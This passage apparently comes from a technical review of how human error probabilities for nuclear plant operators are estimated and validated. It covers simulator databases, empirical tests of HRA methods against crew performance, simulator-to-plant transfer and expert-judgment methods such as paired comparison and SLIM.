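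HuREX has detailed rules for selecting critical tasks, so two analysts should divide an event in much the same way. SACADA leaves more to the judgment of instructors and analysts, but it can collect data continuously without specialists to watch the recordings. With enough data, it could supply error rates for specific contexts. HuREX can already produce HEPs from a fairly small set of scenarios by assuming that its factors have the same effects in other scenarios.

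### What the simulator counts leave out

Kim and colleagues note that large earthquakes, fires in the control room and work outside it hardly ever occur in training. For these conditions, they suggest using expert judgment, the research literature, or multipliers from older HRA methods. When Chang and Franklin described SACADA, it did not cover actions outside the control room or responses to real events, but the NRC planned to develop ways of collecting data on both. The NRC's *SACADA for HRA* slides also list severe accidents, digital controls, portable equipment and extreme hazards among the "new" areas for data.

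The three SACADA analyses of feed and bleed also stop at the simulator rate. Chang and Franklin say that an analyst should then adjust this rate for differences between training and a real event, such as stress, the make-up of the crew and the criteria for success. Nelson and colleagues report that their estimate of 0.061 falls within the range from the Halden experiments, but those crews were also working in a simulator.

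Differences between crews are another problem. A scenario in SACADA typically has 12 to 15 crews, so the 1,169 data points behind one of Chang's rates may come from a small group of people who performed many different tasks, which would make the binomial intervals too narrow. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to treat the differences between crews, plants and scenarios properly.

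Outside researchers can check only part of this work. The NRC has released five spreadsheets with SACADA data up to March 2019, covering the detection of alarms, the reading of indicators, diagnosis, decisions and actions. Each row describes one context and gives the number of trials and of unsatisfactory ratings. Anyone can use these files to repeat the pooling under different rules and see how much an HEP changes. But because each row combines all the trials in a context, users cannot tell whether five failures came from one crew or from five different crews. For HuREX, Kim and colleagues published only sample rows of the table and some of the fitted values.

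## How well do predicted probabilities match observed failures?

Analysts using HRA methods usually come within a factor of ten of the reference value for a task, and they can broadly tell the hardest tasks from the easier ones. But they tend to underestimate how often crews fail at the hardest tasks. Small human error probabilities have hardly been checked, because a test with 10 or 14 crews is too small to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand.

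### Early checks of the handbook

Simulator checks of THERP began soon after the 1980 draft of the handbook. EPRI and Oak Ridge National Laboratory had recorded operators responding to simulated emergencies, using software that logged every control they moved. *Simulator data on human error probabilities* (1981) describes how Sandia, where Swain worked, used the recordings to obtain error rates for the handbook's task elements. The analysts turned each log into a timeline and a summary of the operators' actions, then searched for steps the operators had left out or done wrongly. They called the recordings the only practical experimental source of such data at the time.

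A log of this kind records correct actions as well as errors, so it supplies the denominator for an error rate, which event reports lack. But it covers only what operators do with the controls. If an operator misreads a meter but still takes the right action, the log doesn't record the misreading, and a wrong diagnosis appears only as a series of wrong or missing actions. The tapes were therefore better suited to checking the handbook's values for operating controls than its values for reading displays.

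### Examination results and a short form of THERP

In 1987 Swain published a shorter version of THERP, known as ASEP after the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program. He described it as "somewhat conservative", meaning its HEPs should be higher than real error rates. In 1995 Gore, Dukelow and colleagues tested that description in *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, using results from the simulator examinations that American operators take to keep their licenses. Examiners failed individual operators on 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, a rate of 1.1% (95% interval about 0.8% to 1.5%).

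The researchers had planned to calculate a failure rate for each type of task, but 45 failures were too few, so they grouped the tasks by predicted HEP instead. Four of the laboratory's license examiners used ASEP to estimate HEPs for 162 randomly chosen tasks and all 45 failed tasks. The researchers used the random sample to estimate how many of the 4,071 tasks belonged in each group, and counted the failures in each. If, for example, a quarter of the sample and 20 of the 45 failures fell in the group with the highest HEPs (these numbers are invented), that group would contain about 1,020 tasks and have a failure rate of about 2%. The researchers could then compare that rate with the group's average predicted HEP.

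On average, the predicted HEPs were twice the observed failure rate, a statistically significant difference, so Swain's description was right on average. The safety margin was uneven, however. Predictions were close to the observed rate where ASEP gave low HEPs and well above it where ASEP gave high ones. The researchers could also reject, at a significance level near 1%, the hypothesis that the predictions were unrelated to the true probabilities.

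The examination reports contained almost nothing about each plant's instruments and procedures, so the license examiners relied on their years of watching operators take such examinations. Someone with less experience might have made less accurate predictions. This test of ASEP also covered only individuals carrying out actions after a diagnosis, so it did not check the method's allowance for colleagues who notice a mistake.

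### Kirwan's comparison of three methods

Maguire's *Validating a Process for Understanding Human Error Probabilities* summarizes a British test of three methods, THERP, HEART and JHEDI, that Kirwan led in the 1990s. Thirty assessors, ten for each method, estimated human error probabilities for 30 nuclear plant tasks for which the researchers knew the true values. The estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of them.

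A factor of ten is a generous margin. If the true HEP is 0.003, any estimate from 0.0003 to 0.03 counts as a success. An assessor who wrote 0.01 for every task would meet this standard whenever the true value was between 0.001 and 0.1, which covers much of the usual range. The correlations are better evidence for the methods, because that assessor's estimates would not correlate with the true values. Of the estimates, 28% were wrong by more than a factor of ten, an error large enough to change which failure dominates a risk model.

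Maguire made a similar check of HEART for helicopter crews, and the result depended heavily on the reference value. HEART gave an HEP of 0.054 for a landing at night. US Army records listed 15 human errors in landings over two years, and Maguire estimated from experts' figures for flying hours that crews had made 18,000 landings. That gave a recorded rate of 0.00083, so the prediction was 65 times as high. Maguire argued that crews seldom report errors that have no consequences. Using a published rule that there are 600 such events for every serious one, he raised the recorded rate a hundredfold to 0.083. The prediction then agreed within a factor of two, but the correction was much larger than the factor of ten he used as his test of agreement.

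### Fourteen crews at Halden

By the 2000s, analysts had many methods to choose from. In 2006 the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* responded to frequent criticisms that practitioners treated human performance inconsistently and that methods made different assumptions, which could change the results. The NRC and organizations from nine other countries then took part in the International HRA Empirical Study, which tested the methods against crews' actual performance. The NRC published the overall results in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014).

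The crews worked in the Halden Reactor Project's full-scope research simulator in Norway, which is modeled on a French reactor of Westinghouse design. Its controls are on computer screens, while the crews' own plant had conventional panels, so the crews trained on the screens first. All 14 crews from the plant took part, each with three operators instead of the larger team that would handle such an emergency at the plant. An expert in the gallery took the role of everyone outside the control room, speaking with the crews by telephone.

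Each crew faced two kinds of accident, in an easy and a hard version:

| Accident | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube rupture | Radiation alarms and other signs point to the rupture | A steam line breaks at the same time, and the radiation indications fail |
| Total loss of feedwater | Instruments show the water levels correctly | A weak pump seems to offer another source of water, and two of three steam generators show levels that are too high |

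In the hard feedwater accident, the procedure told crews to start feed-and-bleed cooling when the level in two steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the readings were stuck above 12%, so a crew that followed the instruction literally would never start it.

Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions. They received descriptions of the scenarios, the procedures and the crews' training, and could ask questions but not visit the plant or interview the operators. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance. Halden staff analyzed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and a separate group of assessors reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

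### From failure counts to reference values

The organizers defined each human failure event in advance, usually with a time limit, because crews that make mistakes in a tube rupture generally have time to recover before the core is in danger. They then derived a range for each event's true HEP using Bayesian analysis. One of their priors, the Jeffreys prior, counts as half a failure and half a success. If x of n crews fail, the result is a beta distribution with parameters x + 0.5 and n − x + 0.5. The table shows the 5th and 95th percentiles that this formula gives for the published counts:

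| Event | Crews that failed | 90% range for the HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a leaking relief valve that the indicator shows as closed | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to nearly 1 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators dry out, hard version | 7 of 10 | 0.44 to 0.88 |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator, hard version | 7 of 14 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure, hard version | 2 of 14 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
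| Lower the reactor's pressure, easy version | 1 of 14 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator, easy version | 1 of 14 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Cool the reactor quickly, easy version | 1 of 14 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Cool the reactor quickly, hard version | 0 of 14 | 0.0001 to 0.13 |
| Stop the emergency injection of water, easy version | 0 of 14 | 0.0001 to 0.13 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators dry out, easy version | 0 of 10 | 0.0002 to 0.17 |
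| Start feed and bleed within 25 minutes after they dry out, hard version | 0 of 7 | 0.0003 to 0.23 |
| Isolate a leaking relief valve that the indicator shows as open | 0 of 7 | 0.0003 to 0.23 |

The feedwater rows include only ten crews because of simulator problems. The assessors did not use the averages of these distributions as reference values. When none of 14 crews fails, the average is 0.5/15, or 0.033, and most of that comes from the prior.

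The two rows for the leaking valve show how much context can matter. The valve leaked by the same amount in both cases, and crews had five minutes to close a second valve behind it. All seven crews whose indicator showed the leaking valve as open closed the second valve in time, but none of the seven whose indicator showed it as closed did.

All three SACADA estimates from the previous section fall within the range for feed and bleed in the easy version, but that range is so wide that this only weakly supports any of them.

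### How the predictions compared

Analysts did best at recognizing hard events. Nearly all predicted an HEP above 0.1 for feed and bleed with the faulty level readings. Together, their predictions ranked the four hardest events in the tube rupture scenarios correctly. They did not clearly distinguish among the five easier events, although some of these could not be told apart by the crews' difficulties either.

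Individual analyses did worse than the group as a whole. Many ranked the events differently from the crews' results, and some predicted HEPs within a factor of ten of each other for events that ranged from no failures to failure by most crews. A risk model built on such an analysis would assign similar failure probabilities to a task that most crews fail and one that almost none do.

The most serious errors were predictions that were too low for the hardest events. Many of the HEPs for feed and bleed with faulty readings, and a notable number for the two hardest tube rupture events, were below 0.44, the lower end of the range. According to the NRC, some analysts did not consider diagnosis at all, while others correctly named the conditions that would trouble the crews but did not raise the HEP to match. Methods that ask analysts to describe how a crew could fail often gave accurate accounts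 of what crews later did, but their HEPs were not consistently closer to the observed results.

The methods also differed widely from one another, with predictions for each tube rupture event spanning a factor of up to about 100 even without the highest and the lowest. For the feedwater events, they spanned a factor of about ten. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2016) warn in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* against reading the narrower span as an improvement in the methods. By the time the teams analyzed the feedwater events, they had discussed the crews' performance in the tube rupture scenarios, and many used the same THERP rules for dependence, which would make their answers more alike.

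In the Halden results, no method, including SPAR-H and ASEP, was always too high or always too low. The results therefore do not support the assumption, common among regulators, that a simple method gives pessimistic values and can safely be used to screen out unimportant events. ASEP's tendency to overestimate in the licensing examinations did not carry over to these accidents.

Assumptions about dependence led to an error in the opposite direction. Seven crews failed to start feed and bleed before the steam generators dried out, but all seven started it within the next 25 minutes, one with only a minute to spare. New information helped them, because the faulty level readings became flat lines once the steam generators were empty, which made it easier to see that the instruments had failed. Most analysts had assumed that the first failure would make a second more likely. THERP's rule for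 high dependence never gives a probability below 0.5, and many predictions were above 0.23, the upper end of the range.

### Several teams using one method

The Halden study could not separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people using it, because only SPAR-H had two teams. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a smaller follow-up on an American plant's training simulator. Nine teams applied four methods, with two or three teams for each. Besides ASEP and SPAR-H, they used ATHEANA, in which experts write failure stories and judge how probable each one is, and a combination of EPRI methods based on decision trees and response times.

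Only four crews took part. All four failed to protect the seals of the main coolant pumps after losing cooling water, and three failed to control a tube rupture that followed a loss of feedwater. All four started feed and bleed, and none of the three crews observed in a standard tube rupture failed.

According to Liao and colleagues, the predictions again followed the order of difficulty in most cases and were again too low for the hardest events. Predictions for most events spanned a factor of 10 to 30. Every team rated the standard tube rupture as the easiest event, but their HEPs for it differed by a factor of about 1,000, mainly because two teams' estimates were far from the rest. The teams agreed most closely on an event that had no observations. It could arise only if a crew failed to shut down the reactor by hand, and every crew succeeded.

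Teams using ASEP, ATHEANA and the EPRI combination agreed with one another somewhat better than the SPAR-H teams did. Liao and colleagues do not consider this conclusive because two or three teams per method are too few to rank the methods. Some of the disagreement came from the analysts. One EPRI team misunderstood the definition of an event, and two of the three EPRI teams gave no credit for recovery in the standard tube rupture.

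An analysis can also reach a reasonable total error probability for the wrong reasons. Feed and bleed was a difficult event because the instruments showed a flow of water that was not reaching the steam generators. One ASEP team predicted that most of the risk came from carrying out the action, but diagnosis was harder.

### What a handful of crews can test

Even a small sample can show that a predicted HEP was too low if most crews fail. If the true HEP were 0.1, seven or more of ten crews would fail in only about one in 110,000 such experiments. The finding that many predictions were too low for the hardest events is therefore solid for these crews, even though there were only ten or 14 of them.

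The same experiments can hardly test low predictions, because all 14 crews would probably succeed whether the true HEP was 0.01 (an 87% chance) or 0.001 (a 99% chance). Most predictions for the easier tube rupture events fell within the range for each event, but this is weak support, because for some of these events any HEP between 0.0001 and 0.13 would have passed.

The organizers also ranked the events by difficulty, using near misses and the trouble crews had. For example, one of 14 crews failed to lower the reactor's pressure in the easy version, and one failed to isolate the steam generator. But three crews had problems with the pressure and only one with the isolation, so the organizers ranked lowering the pressure as harder. The ranking is more informative than the failure counts, but it also relies on judgment. Halden staff and the assessors agreed on it together after the assessors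 had read the predictions. The NRC says the predictions did not influence the ranking.

The failure counts also depend on definitions. In the hard tube rupture, seven crews missed the time limit for isolating the steam generator, but every crew isolated it eventually. A risk model that considers only core damage might count no failures. Success could be accidental. Of the three crews that started feed and bleed in time despite the faulty readings, two had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure until it met a different condition for starting. The third had noticed the faulty readings, but had more time because it had been slow to lower the pressure in the steam generators. Liao and colleagues say that many of the limits were stricter than those in ordinary risk models, and that the HEPs from these studies should not be used directly in such models.

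The examinations that Gore and colleagues used supplied 4,071 marked tasks, enough to detect a twofold bias in the average, but very little information about any single task. Halden recorded a few tasks in detail, with too few runs to measure a low human error probability.

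## Do error rates from simulators hold in a real plant?

Simulator error rates are probably too low for many real events, because most known differences between a simulator and a plant would help crews in the simulator. The size of the gap is uncertain. The most direct comparison, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory led in the early 1980s, measured how quickly operators responded, not how often they failed.

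The issue is ecological validity, which is whether behavior in a test matches behavior in the setting the test represents. Running more crews gives a more precise estimate of the simulator's error rate, but that rate will still be wrong for the plant if crews behave differently there. Gore and colleagues had 4,071 marked examination tasks, but they put this question outside the scope of their study and warned that their results allowed no direct conclusions about real accidents.

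### How the simulator differs from the plant

Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Krois and Haas (1985) reviewed the Oak Ridge experiments in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* and thought this would make operators notice symptoms sooner than in a real plant. That should lower the error rate, especially for detecting a fault.

Crews also know they are being watched. In the Oak Ridge experiments they wore wireless microphones, two cameras filmed them, and colleagues from the same training group noted what they did. Most people take more care under observation, which would lower the error rate, but an operator afraid of failing an examination may do worse. AI models that recognize a test raise a similar problem.

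The effect of removing real danger is harder to judge. If stress raises error rates, as THERP assumes, simulator rates are too low. But danger can also make people careful, as Bott suggested for the technicians who handled explosives at Pantex. The lack of consequences may matter more for decisions. Feed-and-bleed cooling can release radioactive water into the reactor building, so a real crew may delay it, hoping to restore the feedwater. A crew in a simulator loses nothing by starting promptly, so simulator rates for starting too late may be lower than those in a real plant.

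Rehearsal also lowers the error rate. This does not necessarily bias the estimate, since crews would bring the same training to a real accident, but it does if the real event departs from the script or if crews tell each other what is coming. The Oak Ridge researchers asked operators not to discuss the events, so that later crews would not be forewarned.

Simulator sessions also leave out long, quiet shifts. In a real plant, a fault may come at four in the morning after months without one, when the crew is tired and no longer expects trouble. Simulator error rates therefore probably understate how often crews miss faults, especially those that develop slowly.

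The choice of scenarios can raise the error rate. For one Oak Ridge experiment, the utility's instructors combined a steam line break with the loss of the reactor's water storage tank to challenge the crew. Error rates from such exercises would be too high for ordinary events. But the researchers also chose events that were easy to simulate and had actions they could measure, which can exclude some of the hardest situations.

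### Response times at Oak Ridge

The Oak Ridge work began with a draft American standard on when designers could rely on operators to take a safety action and when they had to automate it. That depended on how long operators take to respond, and few plant records showed this. An early study for the NRC proposed measuring response times in simulators and calibrating them against the existing plant records. It gave an optimistic assessment of the chances of finding enough records by searching the NRC's files and visiting plants.

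According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions*, Memphis State University collected the plant data and the General Physics Corporation collected the simulator data. Both recorded how long operators took to perform their first correct manual action in response to an abnormal event.

The plant data was scarce and imprecise. Event reports had misleading titles, and many plants had no usable record of when things happened. Operators filled in some logs by hand, often after the event, and rounded times to the nearest minute, so a 40-second response could be recorded as a full minute.

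Krois and Haas report that experienced operators of boiling water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the field, and with less variation. For pressurized water reactors, however, relatively inexperienced operators took at least as long in the simulator as operators typically did in the field. When the researchers used field data from the plant whose control room the simulator copied, the simulator and field times became more comparable. Krois and Haas called the findings "suggestive, though certainly not conclusive".

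Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982), in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, separated events that occur suddenly from events that develop slowly. The median response time and the spread were much larger for slow events in the field, but not in the simulator. One would expect this if real crews take time to realize that a slow drift is a problem, while simulator crews are already looking for one. Beare and colleagues instead attributed the extreme variation in the field to the wide variety of circumstances in which real events happen, which the simulator events had not reproduced.

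A sixfold difference in response time between simulator and plant can greatly change a human error probability (HEP) when a crew has a deadline. Krois and Haas report that the simulator times fitted a lognormal distribution, and Beare and colleagues found that the 95th percentile was on average five times the median. As an invented example, suppose crews have ten minutes to act and their median time in the simulator is one minute. With that spread, about 0.9% of crews would miss the deadline. If the median in the plant is six minutes and the spread is the same, about 30% would miss it. If the plant crews had an hour to act, about 0.9% would miss the deadline.

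*A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) raised a similar concern about a method that predicts response times from an estimated median. It questioned the ways of estimating that median, particularly from simulator measurements, based partly on operators' accounts of how their behavior differs between simulator and plant.

The Oak Ridge comparison is of little use for estimating errors that do not involve a deadline. The simulator crews left out about 5% of the required actions, though a report to the NRC on the boiling water exercises described that figure as based on limited data. The calibration compared only response times, and Krois and Haas found no apparent relationship between response times and error rates. An analyst therefore cannot use the finding that crews are six times slower in the plant to estimate how many steps they will leave out.

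### Simplified simulators and student operators

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and Chosun University in Korea have tested whether results transfer from cheap, simplified simulators to full-scope ones, rather than to a real plant. Students are easier to recruit than licensed operators, and a simplified simulator needs only one person. *Empirical Data Collection of Operational Scenarios* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compared students with professionals to provide data for HUNTER, a project that simulates operators on a computer.

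Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, put results from 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students next to the HuREX data from full-scope simulators. The participants worked alone on two simulators. Rancor, from Idaho, shows a small, simplified plant in three windows. The Compact Nuclear Simulator, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, models a Westinghouse reactor and has more complicated systems and procedures. The table adds omissions and wrong actions together:

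| Task | Rancor, students | Rancor, operators | Compact, students | Compact, operators | HuREX, licensed crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the state of an indicator | 6 / 1,370 (0.4%) | 0 / 1,417 | 22 / 1,754 (1.3%) | 10 / 1,786 (0.6%) | 19 / 9,572 (0.2%) |
| Operate a simple control, such as closing a valve | 2 / 1,342 (0.15%) | 2 / 1,323 (0.15%) | 9 / 963 (0.9%) | 8 / 1,041 (0.8%) | 37 / 2,762 (1.3%) |
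| Set a control to a chosen value | 23 / 556 (4.1%) | 17 / 565 (3.0%) | 3 / 259 (1.2%) | 0 / 274 | 4 / 87 (4.6%) |
| Control the plant dynamically, such as cooling the reactor with bypass valves | 22 / 44 (50%) | 15 / 43 (35%) | 5 / 118 (4.2%) | 1 / 128 (0.8%) | 29 / 556 (5.2%) |
| All tasks | 78 / 8,307 (0.9%) | 54 / 8,368 (0.6%) | 86 / 9,048 (1.0%) | 28 / 9,360 (0.3%) | 189 / 31,962 (0.6%) |

Licensed operators on Rancor had the same overall error rate as the HuREX crews, 0.6%, but only because differences between types of task averaged out. The operators' error rate on Rancor was nearly seven times the HuREX rate for dynamic control and about one-ninth of it for simple controls. On the compact simulator, their rate for dynamic control was well below that of the HuREX crews, but they made one error in 128 attempts, which is compatible with a rate of up to 4.3%.

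The comparison has other weaknesses. The mix of tasks differed between simulators. The HuREX figures for following and directing procedures come from older control rooms, because the participants in the simplified simulators used paper procedures. Testing people alone also cannot measure how often colleagues catch a mistake. In the digital control rooms, HuREX crews recovered from 15 of 27 errors in gathering and reporting information.

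Students made about one and a half times as many errors per task as operators on Rancor and three times as many on the compact simulator. The difference varied with the task. When identifying the overall state of the plant on the compact simulator, students made nine errors in 30 attempts and operators made none. When moving from one procedure step to another on Rancor, operators made 15 errors in 982 attempts and students made nine in 993.

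*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* reanalyzes three studies for the NRC, including one with 71 students and one with 18 expert operators, and argues that novices can stand in for experts. But the measure was response to workload, and two groups can find the same task equally tiring and still make different numbers of errors.

Park and colleagues intend the simplified data to complement full-scope studies, not replace them. They propose statistical models that would estimate full-scope error rates from the simplified data. These models would need a separate correction for each kind of task, because the conversion depends on the task. Even if accurate, they would predict error rates in a full-scope simulator, not in a real plant.

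### A digital interface with built-in traps

More recently, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared a simulator with the field in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*. They examined 59 reported events at Chinese plants between 2021 and 2025, then ran an experiment in which people looked up and checked plant parameters on a simulator. The participants made 22 errors in 518 tasks (4.25%), which they describe as matching a range of 4% to 6% from historical events.

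The participants were six graduate students with some training in plant operation, although the discussion refers to them as operators. Their individual error rates ranged from 2.3% to 7%. If all 518 tasks were independent, the 95% interval for the overall error rate would be about 2.7% to 6.4%, but it should be wider because only six people did the tasks.

Xiao and colleagues also designed the experiment to produce errors by building traps from the reported events into the tasks, including systems with similar names and codes that differ by one character. The 4.25% error rate therefore applies to confusing displays rather than to an average screen in a digital control room. It includes four cases of hesitating or giving up, without which it would be 3.5%.

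The denominator of the error rate is also unclear. Five scenarios with six or seven tasks each would give one student at most 35 tasks, but the results list 86 or 87 for each student. Each task may have contained several checks, in which case the six students did at most 210 tasks and the error rate per task could be about 10%.

The match with the field is weak evidence because the 59 reports do not include the number of opportunities for error, so nobody can calculate a rate of 4% to 6% from them alone. Xiao and colleagues also found no significant difference between the kinds of error in the experiment and in the events (p = 0.81). But with 22 errors, the test could have missed a large difference, and some similarity was inevitable because the traps came from the events.

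Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested students on checking parameters, not licensed operators in a full emergency, and that the simulator may not reproduce the pressures of a plant. An analyst could try to correct for the use of students by dividing their error rate by the ratio of student to operator errors in the Korean experiments. That would give 2.9% using the Rancor ratio and 1.3% using the compact simulator ratio, but neither ratio comes from this kind of task.

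### Do ratios transfer better than rates?

Some researchers expect relative effects to transfer from simulators to plants even if absolute error rates do not. Swain and Guttmann took this view when they borrowed ratios from university experiments. Suppose crews fail 1% of the time when calm and 4% when rushed in a plant, but 0.5% and 2% in a simulator. The ratio is four in both settings, so an analyst can take it from the simulator and multiply it by a base rate from another source.

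The ratio of rushed to calm crews' error rates in a simulator holds in a real plant only if the simulator changes both rates by the same factor. If expecting a fault prevents most of the errors that calm crews make but few of those that rushed crews make, the simulator might show error rates of 0.2% for calm crews and 3.5% for rushed crews. An analyst who used the resulting ratio of 17.5 would greatly overestimate the effect of being rushed.

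The evidence for relative effects is mixed. In the Korean data, the order of difficulty held up fairly well, but the size of the difference varied widely. Dynamic control had the highest error rate of the four tasks in every column, though for operators on the compact simulator it was practically tied with simple controls. The HuREX crews made errors about four times as often in dynamic control as with simple controls, while the licensed operators on Rancor did so about 230 times as often.

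The field data from Oak Ridge provide a more direct test. The difference between slow and sudden events was large in the plants but absent in the simulator, so an analyst using the simulator's ratio would have concluded that the speed of the event didn't matter. Effects also varied between simulator experiments. Krois and Haas report that operators' experience had inconsistent effects on response times and error rates. Supervisors reported a significantly lower workload with a shift technical advisor in one experiment but not in another.

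### Anchoring the simulator to plant records

The other reply is to correct simulator rates with field data. Researchers find events that happen both in simulators and in plants, compare crews' performance on them, and apply the resulting correction to events that crews have faced only in a simulator. Oak Ridge's calibration attempted this and produced a correction factor of six or seven for one group of operators and roughly one for another, so a single correction for all plants would have been badly wrong for at least one group.

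Anchoring simulator data to plant events is easier for response times than for error rates, because every response gives a time but most contain no error. For example, thirty similar plant events without an error are far too few to confirm a simulator error rate of 1%.

The NRC's *A Formalized Approach for the Collection of HRA Data* (2014) describes a way to get more information from each simulator run. For a task with a time limit, researchers record how much of the available time a crew used, so a crew that takes 20 of 40 minutes counts the same as one that takes 10 of 20. Researchers can then see how close successful crews came to failing and compare plants with different time limits. The method could also make field records more useful, but only if they include accurate times.

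Plant records also often cover different events from the ones an analyst needs to assess. The early NRC study, for example, analyzed how long operators took to reset emergency injection after it had started unnecessarily. A correction based on such events may not apply to a large pipe break. Krois and Haas thought extrapolation was especially problematic for rare events that put operators under high stress and workload, which also have the fewest records to calibrate against.

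## How is expert judgment turned into an error probability?

Experts can estimate an error probability directly, or they can compare or rate tasks. In the second case, an analyst converts their answers into probabilities, using tasks with known HEPs as reference points. Both methods can be used for events too rare to leave any records. But researchers have checked few of the estimates against observed error rates, so the usual evidence for them is that experts agree with one another.

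Demand for HEPs grew after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, to which human errors contributed. Risk analysts needed the numbers quickly, and Seaver and Stillwell (1983) considered simulator studies too slow and expensive to supply them in time. Their report for the NRC, *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations*, described five procedures, including early forms of the three below.

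### Stating the probability outright

In direct numerical estimation, an expert reads a description of a possible error and marks its probability on a printed scale. *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (Comer, Seaver and colleagues, 1984) tested this procedure with a logarithmic scale from 1 chance in 1 to 1 in 10 million, on which each tenfold drop in probability covered the same distance. Each expert marked a best estimate with a cross, then added two slashes to show the range in which they were 90% sure the probability would stay, whatever the operator, plant or conditions.

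The task description needs the most care, because experts fill any gap with their own assumptions. Even vocabulary can mislead them. For example, operators use the term "meter banding" for what risk analysts call "limit marks" on a meter.

The experts work alone, and the analyst combines their answers with a geometric mean. In one example from Comer and colleagues, five experts give 0.001, 0.01, 0.003, 0.0004 and 0.005, and the combined HEP is 0.0023. In a geometric mean, an estimate three times too high counts as equally wrong as one three times too low.

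Comer and colleagues add two checks. The analyst first measures how similarly the experts rank the tasks, using a coefficient that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The analyst then drops any estimate whose logarithm is more than two standard deviations from the mean of the logarithms. The second check can hardly work with a small panel, because one extreme estimate also inflates the standard deviation. Among n estimates, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.8 for five experts and 2.04 for six, the recommended minimum. With six experts, the rule removes an estimate only if the other five are almost identical.

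The analyst can calculate confidence limits from the spread of the answers. In another example, six estimates between 0.004 and 0.02 combine to 0.009, with limits of 0.0054 and 0.015. If 24 experts disagreed to the same extent, the limits would be half as wide on the logarithmic scale. The limits estimate how much the answer would vary between panels of similar people. They would be just as narrow if all the experts were wrong in the same direction.

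### Asking which error is likelier

Many people find it easier to say which of two errors is more likely than to estimate the probability of either. Paired comparison uses only the first kind of judgment. The expert sees every possible pair of tasks and marks the more likely error in each. Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, though an analyst can reduce that to 85 by choosing five of the tasks as standards and comparing every task only with those.

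Comer and colleagues work through an example with 20 experts and six tasks. Seventeen of the experts, or 85%, think an error is more likely in task 5 than in task 1. The analyst looks up the point on a standard normal curve that has 85% of the area below it, which is 1.04. Comparing task 5 with the other four tasks in the same way gives 0.25, 0.39, 0.84 and −0.25. The five values add up to 2.27, which the analyst divides by six, the number of tasks, to get a scale value of 0.38 for task 5. Task 1 has the lowest scale value, −0.64, and task 6 has the highest, 0.84.

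These values give the order and spacing of the tasks, but they are not probabilities. To convert them, the analyst assumes that log HEP = a × scale value + b and needs two tasks with known HEPs to find a and b. If task 1 has an HEP of 0.0004 and task 6 has 0.01, then a is 0.94 and b is −2.80, and task 5 gets an HEP of about 0.004. If task 6 had an HEP of 0.1 instead, the same expert judgments would give task 5 an HEP of 0.018.

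The known HEPs are called anchors. Comer and colleagues found that with two anchors, one extreme value could pull the whole set up or down, and recommended using four. They took anchors from the THERP handbook, simulator studies, and the experts' own direct estimates. The last source still requires asking people for probabilities.

### The success likelihood index

In the success likelihood index method (SLIM), experts judge the conditions of the task. *SLIM-MAUD* (Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues, 1984) illustrates the method with an operator who must diagnose the state of the plant and intervene by hand when an emergency feedwater pump fails. The judges first agree on the performance influencing factors that matter. They give the most important one a weight of 100 and weight the others relative to it, and the analyst divides each weight by the sum of the weights. The judges then rate how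 good each factor is in this plant, from 0 (as bad as is credible) to 100 (as good as is credible).

| Factor | Weight | Share of total | Rating | Share × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | 100 | 0.50 | 70 | 35.0 |
| Training | 50 | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Time available | 30 | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Procedures | 20 | 0.10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Index | | | | 46.5 |

To turn the index into a probability, the analyst needs two reference tasks that the same judges have rated. In the example, task A has an index of 80 and an HEP of 0.001, and task B has an index of 20 and an HEP of 0.01. If log HEP is linear in the index, it falls from −2 at task B to −3 at task A, over 60 points. The task at 46.5 is 26.5 points above task B, so its log HEP is −2 − 26.5/60 = −2.44, and its HEP is 0.0036.

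Embrey and colleagues get 0.006 from the same figures, because their formula makes the logarithm of the probability of success linear in the index. When errors are rare, that is almost the same as making the HEP itself linear, and the two versions respond very differently to the reference tasks:

| HEPs of tasks A and B | Result if log HEP is linear | Result if log success probability is linear |
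|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.0060 |
| 0.0001 and 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.0056 |
| 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.058 |

With log HEP, a tenfold error in one anchor changes the result by a factor of about three or four. With log success, the result is almost proportional to the riskier anchor and barely depends on the safer one. Log success also fails for very good conditions, because any index above about 87 gives a probability of success greater than 1. The evidence Embrey and colleagues collected relates the index to log HEP, so that is the version to use.

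The index also shows where an improvement would help. Raising the training rating from 20 to 60 adds 10 points to the index (0.25 × 40) and lowers the HEP from 0.0036 to 0.0025. Embrey and colleagues thought such information would be especially useful to managers.

### Testing the index against known error rates

In 1983 Seaver and Stillwell would not recommend methods of this type without more research, although they thought Embrey's early work was promising. Embrey's pilot test had found a correlation of 0.98 between the index and log success probability, but it covered only six tasks, none of them from nuclear plants.

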